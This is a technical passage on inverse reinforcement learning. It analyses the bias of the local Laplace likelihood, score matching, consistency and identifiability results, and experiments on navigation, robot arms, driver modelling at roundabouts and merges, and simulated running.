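As the analyst collects more demonstrations, the estimate converges to three times the true weight. This factor is the product of two errors. The first is a factor of 3/2, because a Newton step from u covers only a third of the distance to the peak, and the formula therefore counts only two thirds of the reward that the demonstrator missed. The second is a factor of 2, because demonstrators miss half a unit of reward on average under the quadratic model, but a demonstrator with this reward misses only a quarter of a unit.

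The same calculation for r = −θ|u|ᵖ, with p > 1, gives a limit of (p − 1)θ. The estimate is correct for p = 2, twice the true value for p = 3, and half the true value for p = 1.5.

If all the features had the same power, the error would affect only the scale of the reward. But suppose a driver's reward is −u₁² for steering errors and −u₂⁴ for speed errors. The fitted weights converge to 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 1, so speed appears three times as important to the driver, relative to steering, as it really is.

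The approximation is unusually poor in this example because the reward's curvature vanishes at the peak. For a smooth reward with nonzero curvature there, the relative error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/θ. Collecting more demonstrations of the same quality does not reduce this error.

### Score matching

Avoiding the partition function does not require accepting this error. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen proposed score matching, which also uses only derivatives at the data. The score is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the data. For the maximum-entropy model,

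∂ log P(u | x₀) / ∂u = ∂r/∂u = g,

because Z does not depend on the particular actions u. Score matching chooses the weights that bring g as close as possible, on average, to the score of the distribution that produced the demonstrations.

The analyst doesn't know that distribution's score s, but does not need it. Half the average squared difference is

½E‖g − s‖² = ½E‖g‖² − E[gᵀs] + constant.

If p is the density of the demonstrations, then s = ∇p/p, and the middle expectation is the integral of gᵀ∇p. Integration by parts turns this into −E[tr H], provided that p falls to zero at the edges. The analyst therefore minimises the average over the demonstrations of

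½‖g‖² + tr H.

For the reward −φu⁴, the score matching objective at each demonstration is 8φ²u⁶ − 12φu², whose average is lowest at φ = 3E[u²] / (4E[u⁶]). Integration by parts under the true model gives 3E[u²] = 4θE[u⁶], so the estimate converges to θ. The local likelihood uses the same first and second derivatives of the reward at each demonstration, but its estimate is biased in this example.

For weighted features, the first term is half the squared residual. The trace term rewards downward curvature, so setting every weight to zero no longer wins and the analyst needs no normalisation. The solution is

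θ = −A⁻¹b,

where A is the average of GᵀG over the demonstrations and bₖ is the average trace of feature k's Hessian. For the demonstrations at 1.4 and 1.6, this gives 37.5 and 12.5, the same as the local likelihood, which is exact for that reward. *Exponential Family Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Score Matching* (2021) uses a closed form of this kind to learn the dynamics of an environment instead of a reward.

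Score matching also works when the demonstrator optimises locally. The integration by parts holds within each basin separately if few demonstrations fall near its boundary, so the method does not depend on how the demonstrator chose the basin. For the same reason, it provides little information about the relative heights of distant peaks. In the earlier example with peaks at −1 and 1, the difference in height noticeably affects the slope only near the midpoint, where about one demonstration in a million falls if the peaks are equally high.

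One weakness of this method is that it squares the gradient, which emphasises directions of high curvature, as in the residual method. This does not bias the estimate when the data are correct, but it wastes information. If one weight governs two actions whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100, the estimate comes almost entirely from the more sharply curved action. The method also requires the density to fall to zero at the edges, and limits on the actions violate this condition.

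The idea also applies to diffusion-based robot policies, which use a learned score to turn random noise into an action in small steps. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) shows that, for a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model, this score is proportional to the gradient of Q with respect to the action. Q includes all the reward that follows an action, so the score does not directly give the reward of a single step. The learned score must also be the gradient of some scalar function. A neural network could instead output a field such as (−u₂, u₁), which circles the origin and is not the gradient of any reward.

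### Consistency for globally optimal demonstrators

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. Several recent theorems establish consistency by assuming that the demonstrator is optimal instead of assuming the maximum-entropy model.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) considers a demonstrator who minimises a discounted cost over an unlimited time. The value of a state is the lowest future cost achievable from it. For every state and action, the immediate cost plus the discounted value of what follows must be at least the value of the current state, and the two must be equal for the actions the demonstrator takes. The method looks for costs and a value function that satisfy both conditions as closely as possible. It represents the value function with polynomials, which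 makes the problem convex.

The first condition covers every state and action, including those far from the demonstrations, so it tests for global optimality. Wang and colleagues object that methods based on first-order conditions may return a cost for which the demonstration is only locally optimal. Their objection depends on the demonstrator planning globally, and the driver who takes the needless detour doesn't plan that way.

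By the theorem, the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost as the number of trajectories and the order of the polynomials increase. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if the solution is unique. Wang and colleagues leave uniqueness to later work but give an example of the difficulty. A demonstrator who always chooses a = 0 is optimal for both the cost a² and the cost a⁴, so observing more of this behaviour cannot distinguish the two costs. The randomness of an imperfect demonstrator can make the reward easier to identify. Under the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrator's actions would scatter around zero, and the shape of the scatter would differ between the two costs.

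The theorem also requires known dynamics in which a small change in the state or action only slightly changes the probabilities of the next states. This excludes the deterministic dynamics of Levine and Koltun's problem, where a slightly different action leads with certainty to a different next state, so the two distributions do not overlap. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* relaxes this requirement enough to allow deterministic systems. It also allows sensor noise if the analyst knows the noise distribution from calibration. It still requires a globally optimal demonstrator, and the recordings must be long enough to include every state that matters later.

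### Identifiability in convex problems

If a problem has only one optimum, a locally optimal demonstration is also globally optimal. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, study linear dynamics, convex costs with non-negative weights, a fixed penalty on effort and limits on the actions. Each set of weights then has exactly one optimal trajectory.

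If every small change in the weights changes the optimal trajectory to first order, the weights are provably locally identifiable, meaning that no other weights close to the true ones produce the same trajectory. The result also requires the trajectory to vary smoothly with the weights, which can fail when an action is just reaching a limit. The fixed penalty on effort sets the scale of the weights.

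Suppose someone gives a cart one push u to minimise w(u − 3)² + u². The best push is 3w/(w + 1), and its derivative with respect to w is 3/(w + 1)². At w = 1, an error of 0.01 in the recorded push changes the estimate of w by about 0.013. At w = 10, the same error changes it by about 0.4, because the best push is already close to the target of 3 and changes little with w. If the push cannot exceed 1, every w from 0.5 upwards produces a push of 1, so observing that push gives only a lower bound on w.

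Yu and Wang also prove that the error in the weights grows at most in proportion to the noise if the fit worsens at least quadratically with distance from the true weights. The cart example shows that the constant in this bound can still be large.

### Sets of rewards for demonstrators of known skill

An analyst can keep every reward that is consistent with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this for several imperfect demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The analyst declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible total reward. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their declared limits.

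Suppose a commuter takes the side streets, and the analyst assumes this route is at most 1 unit worse than the best one. The penalties a per minute and b per euro must then satisfy a ≤ 1 and 3a ≤ 4b + 1. A second commuter with the same preferences takes the motorway, and the analyst assumes this route is at most 2 units worse than the best one, which adds the condition 4b ≤ 2a + 2. If a is 1, these conditions put b between 0.5 and 1. The true values, a = 1 and b = 1, are on the boundary of the set that satisfies all three conditions. If the analyst had allowed the second commuter a shortfall of only 1 unit, the last condition would have been 4b ≤ 2a + 1, and the set would have excluded the true values.

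The theorems therefore assume that the declarations do not exclude the true reward. Under that assumption, adding demonstrators can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues work with finitely many states and actions, and scale the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. When earlier demonstrators have visited 50 state-action pairs and a new one spends a fifth of the time on other pairs, the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's declared shortfall is below 0.2/50, or 0.004. The set can also shrink with larger shortfalls.

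They bound the remaining ambiguity, measured as the most a truly optimal demonstrator could fall short under any reward in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average shortfall. Another is small, even without a near-optimal demonstrator, if the demonstrators are varied enough to expose every seriously wrong reward and their declared shortfalls are close to their actual ones.

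Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also construct data for which the first bound is arbitrarily small, but a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method both keep a fixed error. This proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. As with exact optimality, the demonstrations can never rule out a constant reward, such as one that sets both of the commuters' penalties to zero, so the analyst needs a further rule to exclude it.

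The declared shortfall compares a demonstration with the best behaviour anywhere, so the analyst would have to declare a large one for a skilled driver on a needlessly long route. The set would then include many rewards that the driver's smooth turns contradict. A local version could limit the reward still available near each demonstration, −½gᵀH⁻¹g. The long route would not require a looser limit, and the smooth turns would still restrict the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights that satisfy this limit and keep −H positive definite form a convex set, so the analyst could still search it efficiently.

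## How well the estimated rewards perform in experiments

An estimated reward is easiest to check in simulation, where the experimenter wrote the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward behind a recording of a human driver, so researchers use the estimate to predict how the person drives and compare the prediction with the recording. Levine and Koltun ran both kinds of test in 2012.

### Navigation with locally optimal examples

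In the navigation task, a point moves across a plane in continuous steps. The true reward has a Gaussian peak in the centre with four pits around it, and a penalty equal to the squared size of each action. The features are a grid of 25 evenly spaced Gaussians and the squared size of the action, which together represent the true reward well.

To score an estimate, they choose 32 random starting states outside the training data and plan the best path from each under both the estimated reward and the true reward. They call the amount by which the first path earns less true reward than the second the reward loss. In the earlier example with side streets of heights 8 and 10, an estimate that makes the planner choose the first street has a reward loss of 2. Doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged, so the reward loss tests the ratios of the weights but not their scale.

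The planner searches the whole plane with value iteration on a grid and then refines the path. This test is hard for a local method because the estimated reward must also correctly rank paths far from the demonstrations.

Levine and Koltun tested the methods with increasing numbers of examples, either globally or locally optimal, and repeated each test eight times. With locally optimal examples, both versions of their method converged to the correct behaviour, and the version with weighted features needed fewer examples than the Gaussian-process version. Maximum-entropy IRL did not converge, however many examples it was given. Dvijotham and Todorov's value-function method generalised poorly to parts of the plane outside the examples.

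The locally optimal examples came from an optimiser that started with random actions and improved them until it reached a nearby local optimum. The local likelihood suits examples produced this way, but the maximum-entropy model does not. The experiment shows that a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions can make the estimated reward much worse, but it does not show how often people behave like this optimiser.

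The baseline was also handicapped by discretisation error, because it needed a grid for both states and actions. The grid is unlikely to explain the whole failure, since the baseline also used one for the globally optimal examples, and Levine and Koltun report a failure to converge only for the locally optimal ones. But the globally optimal examples began as grid solutions, which may have suited a grid-based method. A global likelihood based on sampling would have been a cleaner comparison.

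The features probably helped the local method rank distant paths. The examples started at random places and the Gaussians overlapped, so most of the features had some slope or curvature along at least one example. If all the examples had stayed in one corner, the local likelihood would have contained almost no information about the Gaussians on the far side.

### Robot arms with more joints

In the second task, the demonstrator controls the torques on a planar robot arm, and the reward depends on the position of the hand. Using a two-link arm and globally optimal examples, Levine and Koltun compared the grid of Gaussian features with a much simpler set, the hand's two coordinates. Only their Gaussian-process version learned the reward from the coordinates, since a weighted sum of coordinates has no peak.

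When they then added links, the quality of the estimated reward hardly changed, and the computing time of the local method grew slowly. The computing time of Dvijotham and Todorov's method grew exponentially, and maximum-entropy IRL became impractical beyond two links.

This is good evidence that the local likelihood makes high-dimensional problems manageable. It is weaker evidence about how hard the rewards were to learn, because the reward still depended on the hand's position in a plane. Adding links enlarged the state space, but the same 26 weights had to be estimated.

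### Three driving styles in a simulator

To test the method with people, Levine and Koltun built a driving simulator with continuous control of the accelerator, brakes and steering. They fitted the Gaussian-process version to sixteen 13-second examples of three styles. The aggressive driver cuts off other cars, the evasive driver goes fast but keeps clear of them, and the tailgater follows closely. The table compares the paths that the estimated rewards produce with human drives from the same starting states, which they had not used for fitting. In the table, "close" means within two car lengths.

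| Style | Path | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Estimated reward | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Estimated reward | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Estimated reward | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

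The estimates clearly separate the three styles, and the simulated speeds for the first two closely match the human speeds. The simulated tailgater drives 15 percent slower than the human. It never spends time close in front of another car, while the human does for 7 seconds. The human may have overtaken some cars that the simulated driver stayed behind.

The test includes no other method because methods that need a grid could not handle the simulator. The statistics are averages, so different rewards could also produce similar values.

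### A sampling method on real roads

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, compared the local likelihood with a sampling method on recordings of real traffic. Their sampler builds alternative trajectories in three steps:

1. It lays out possible paths as chains of points. Simulated forces pull neighbouring points together, push them away from obstacles and draw them towards the lane centre. A search keeps the collision-free paths on which the forces are small.
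2. A steering controller follows each path, which smooths out corners that a car could not take.
3. For each path, the sampler computes the fastest speed profile within the car's physical limits and adds variations around it. When two cars meet, it does this separately for yielding and for passing.

The method then approximates Z by summing exp(r) over the samples. Rather than dividing each term by the probability of drawing that sample, as importance sampling does, it splits the space of feature values into bins and resamples so that each bin contains roughly the same number of trajectories. So besides differing in whether they look beyond the demonstration, the two methods differ in how they treat alternatives: the fitted model treats them as evenly spread over feature values, whereas Levine and Koltun's model treats them as evenly spread over action sequences.

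The data came from cars at two roundabouts. In the test without interaction, Wu and colleagues used 80 trajectories for training and 33 for testing, with four features describing speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). In the test with interaction, they used 150 pairs of cars for training and 83 for testing, and added two features for the distance between the cars. The third method in the table approximates Z using only the best trajectory. The fourth, guided cost learning, used a neural network without the hand-made features.

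| | Sampling | Local likelihood | Best trajectory | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance error, no interaction (m) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.73 |
| Mean distance error, interaction (m) | 0.066 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.53 |
| Test log likelihood, no interaction | −239 | −662 | −399 | −1,378 |
| Test log likelihood, interaction | −516 | −595 | −802 | −1,197 |
| Training time, no interaction (minutes) | 6 | 60 | 1,800 | 40 |
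| Training time, interaction (minutes) | 5 | 90 | 1,260 | 30 |

Without interaction, the sampling method's prediction error is only 2 centimetres lower than the local likelihood's, a small difference compared with the variation between test trajectories. With interaction, its error is less than half the local likelihood's, possibly because its samples include both yielding and passing, so the driver's choice between them provides evidence about the interaction features. But the best-trajectory method also looks for alternatives away from the demonstration, and its error is the same as the local likelihood's. The best-trajectory optimiser may have missed the other manoeuvre, or the sampling method's advantage may come from its realistic trajectories.

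The resampling step does not explain the advantage either. With interaction, the error was 0.067 metres without resampling and 0.072 with it. (The main comparison gives 0.066 for the version with resampling.) Without interaction, resampling reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres.

The training times probably depend heavily on the code. Wu and colleagues attribute the local method's time to computing gradients and Hessians. For a weighted sum of four features, a program needs to compute these derivatives only once per demonstration, and a 10-second crossing with two controls gives a 200 by 200 Hessian. Solving 80 systems of that size takes well under a second on a modern laptop, so an hour of training suggests the program recomputed the derivatives at every step. Wu and colleagues also report that noise and poorly chosen features made the local method numerically unstable, which is a more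 basic problem.

### Why the likelihood scores favour the sampler

The largest difference in the table is in the log likelihoods without interaction, −239 against −662. Wu and colleagues calculate the likelihood of a test trajectory ξ as

exp(r(ξ)) / [exp(r(ξ)) + Σᵢ exp(r(τᵢ))],

where the τᵢ are trajectories from their own sampler. The sampling method trains on a score of almost the same form, with the same kind of alternatives. The local method does not.

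The score also depends on the scale of the weights, which does not affect the predicted trajectories. If −662 is the total for the 33 test trajectories, the average is about −20 per trajectory. A reward of zero everywhere would make all trajectories equally likely, and it would score −20 only if the sampler had produced about 500 million alternatives for each test trajectory. The sampler generates the whole training set in about a minute, so it must have produced far fewer. A reward of zero would therefore have beaten the local method on this measure. If −662 is an average, the conclusion is even stronger.

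The log of this score is a concave function of a common multiplier on the weights. A multiplier of zero gives a higher score than a multiplier of one, so any multiplier in between does too. Shrinking all of the local method's weights by the same factor would therefore have raised its likelihood score without changing its predictions.

Even the true weights could score badly when the likelihood is estimated from a small set of smooth trajectories. Under the maximum-entropy model with a quadratic reward, a demonstrator's total reward is below the maximum by an average of half a unit per action. For 2 seconds of driving with two controls, which is 40 actions, the average gap is 20 units. If the samples include one trajectory close to the maximum, the estimated log likelihood of the demonstration averages about −20 or less. The exact likelihood avoids this problem because it also includes the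 enormous number of slightly imperfect trajectories that the samples leave out.

The baseline may also contain an error. The second-order expansion that Wu and colleagues print for the local method lacks the factor of ½. If their code has the same omission, the local method's weights are all twice as large as they should be, which lowers the likelihood score but leaves their ratios unchanged. The distance errors are therefore a fairer comparison than the likelihoods.

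### One reward for many drivers

Giving every driver the same reward can also lead to poor predictions. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, using the local likelihood throughout. They trained on 210 recordings of cars driving through roundabouts with little interaction and tested on 60 others.

A single reward for all drivers gave a mean error of 9.91 metres. Sorting the drivers into three groups by their feature values and using a separate reward for each group reduced the error to 8.67 metres. Fitting a reward to each training trajectory and averaging the rewards of the 19 most similar ones reduced it to 6.46 metres. The researchers chose 19 because it gave the best result, so the 6.46-metre figure may be slightly optimistic.

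In a simulation with two groups of drivers and known rewards, the corresponding methods had errors of 0.056, 0.0098 and 0.0032 metres. Relying on the single most similar trajectory worked best there. Averaging over many neighbours was more useful for the real recordings because they were noisier and sparser.

If the analyst assumes that all drivers share one reward, differences between them look like random variation. The local likelihood then lowers the weights, and the predicted path fits no individual driver well. A global likelihood would have the same problem, so a comparison that pools all the drivers does not separate this problem from the effects of the local assumption.

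The 9.91 metres is not comparable with the 0.23 metres that Wu and colleagues report for the same likelihood on similar roads, because the features, recordings and printed error formulas differ. The diverse-driver study averages the distance over time steps. Wu and colleagues' formula, read literally, takes the square root of the summed squared distances and then divides by the number of steps, so a constant error of 1 metre over 100 steps comes out as 0.1 metres. Each study's figures can still be used to rank the methods within that study.

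### Merging and changing lanes

Sun and colleagues' 2018 model of ramp merging separates the choice of manoeuvre from its execution. They trained it on 80 merges recorded on a Californian motorway and kept 54 for testing. They predicted the next 3 seconds of 20 test trajectories with a mean error of 0.62 metres (range 0.36 to 1.01). This shows that the local likelihood can give useful predictions within a known manoeuvre, but they did not run another method on these trajectories, so we cannot tell whether it predicts better than the alternatives.

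They compared predictions of the manoeuvre on 2,000 short test segments. Their score adds up squared errors in the predicted probabilities, with extra weight on mistakes that would make an autonomous car too cautious or not cautious enough. Lower is better, and their model scored 0.205, against 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of observations. Their model did worst on the part of the score that measures only the probability of the manoeuvre the driver chose, with 0.112 against 0.056 for the neural network and 0.070 for the hidden Markov model. These scores mainly test the separate model of the decision, and only indirectly test the local likelihood.

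Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, tested whether drivers care about the inconvenience they cause, using 153 lane changes from the same motorway, 100 for training and 53 for testing. They fitted one reward with features for speed, comfort, safety and the target lane, and another that added a courtesy feature, the inconvenience to the driver behind. The second reward produced trajectories closer to the human ones and left that driver a larger gap. Both fits used the same likelihood, so the comparison supports the courtesy feature but does not test the likelihood.

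Adding a courtesy feature lowered the fitted weight on speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000, with the weight on reaching the target lane set to 1 in both fits. Some change is normal when a new feature overlaps with old ones, but hundredfold changes mean that these weights are weak evidence of what the drivers valued.

The description of the fit also leaves unclear what limits the weights. The paper sets the gradient to zero at every demonstration because it assumes the demonstrations are locally optimal. If the program does this too, only the curvature term remains, and the likelihood increases without limit as the weights grow. So either the program keeps the gradient, as in Levine and Koltun's formula, or something else limits the weights.

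### Human running

Park and Levine applied the local likelihood to a simulated human body with 29 degrees of freedom. Motion capture recorded a running person's joint angles but not the torques, so they used an optimiser to find torques that made the simulated body follow those angles, and treated the result as the demonstration. Because these torques depend partly on the tracking objective, their local optimality is not direct evidence about the runner.

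On flat ground, the estimated reward produced a run similar to the original in speed and stride length. A simple hand-written reward for balance, forward speed and low torque produced an unstable, tumbling gait. Park and Levine then pushed the simulated runner sideways with a force of 5,000 newtons for a tenth of a second. Under the estimated reward, the runner took a large sideways step and recovered. A reward for copying the recorded poses produced an implausible slide that needed very large torques. On rough terrain, both rewards worked reasonably well.

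These tests show that the reward is useful in situations outside the recording, which copying the motion would not guarantee, but they do not show that it is the runner's own reward. The fitted target positions for the feet are often several metres above the ground, so they serve to pull the feet in the right direction and are not places the runner wants to reach. The reward also penalizes departures from the recorded arm movements, so part of the behaviour is still copied.

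Park and Levine suggest that the estimated reward also helps the planner avoid poor local optima. This is useful for controlling a robot, but a reward that makes planning easy may not be the one that produced the behaviour. They call their results preliminary and did not compare the local likelihood with another IRL method.

### Predicting behaviour and recovering a reward

Of these experiments, the navigation and robot-arm tests give the best evidence that the local likelihood can recover a reward, because they measure performance under a known reward. But they use the same dynamics for training and testing, so they cannot detect an error that amounts to potential shaping.

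*Diversity in Action* also used known rewards and found that the single-agent method underestimated the weights of interacting agents. It names two studies of real traffic, Sadigh et al. (2018) and Schwarting et al. (2019), that used the local likelihood and treated other cars as obstacles that do not react. Their estimates may have the same bias, but they can't be checked because traffic recordings don't include the true weights.

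Wu and colleagues used real traffic to test whether predictions carry over to new roads. They fitted rewards at roundabouts and applied them to merging on roads with a different layout.

| Mean distance error (m) | Sampling | Local likelihood | Best trajectory | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar roads, no interaction | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.73 |
| New roads, no interaction | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 46.70 |
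| Familiar roads, interaction | 0.066 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.53 |
| New roads, interaction | 0.072 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 4.69 |

The local likelihood's error rises about fourfold without interaction but hardly at all with it, and the sampling method shows the same pattern. All three methods that use hand-made features transfer far better than the neural network, which had little training data. The choice of features seems to matter more for transfer here than the choice between a local and a global likelihood.

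Good predictions on new roads do not show that the estimated weights are correct. The sampling method estimates the weight on jerk relative to forward acceleration as 0.363 without interaction and 0.007 with it. Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers care less about jerk when they interact. But they divide each feature by its largest value in the data, so a difference in the range of jerk between the two sets of recordings would change the weight even if the drivers' preferences stayed the same.

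### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of the local assumption. Recent work, such as the 2025 methods of Mehrdad and colleagues and Ghanem and colleagues, is mostly about better ways to approximate Z globally.

In their 2026 work on feasible reward sets, Kim and colleagues study imperfect demonstrators, but their maximum-entropy baseline represents imperfection as randomness. It multiplies each demonstrator's total reward by a fixed number β, which is smaller for less skilled demonstrators. This does not suit someone who drives well on a poor route. Suppose a driver takes a route that is 10 units worse than the best one on one trip in ten, and the reward peaks for the two routes are equally wide. The model fits this frequency with a β of about 0.22, but then it predicts 4.6 times as much variance in the driver's steering as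 it would with a β of 1, even if a β of 1 fits the steering perfectly.

Wu and colleagues' sampler, which generates yielding and passing trajectories separately, could provide the missing comparison. An analyst could fit the reward once with all the samples and once with only those that match the driver's decision. The features, recordings and method of approximating Z would be the same in both fits, so any difference between the two rewards would come from counting trajectories with the other decision as alternatives.
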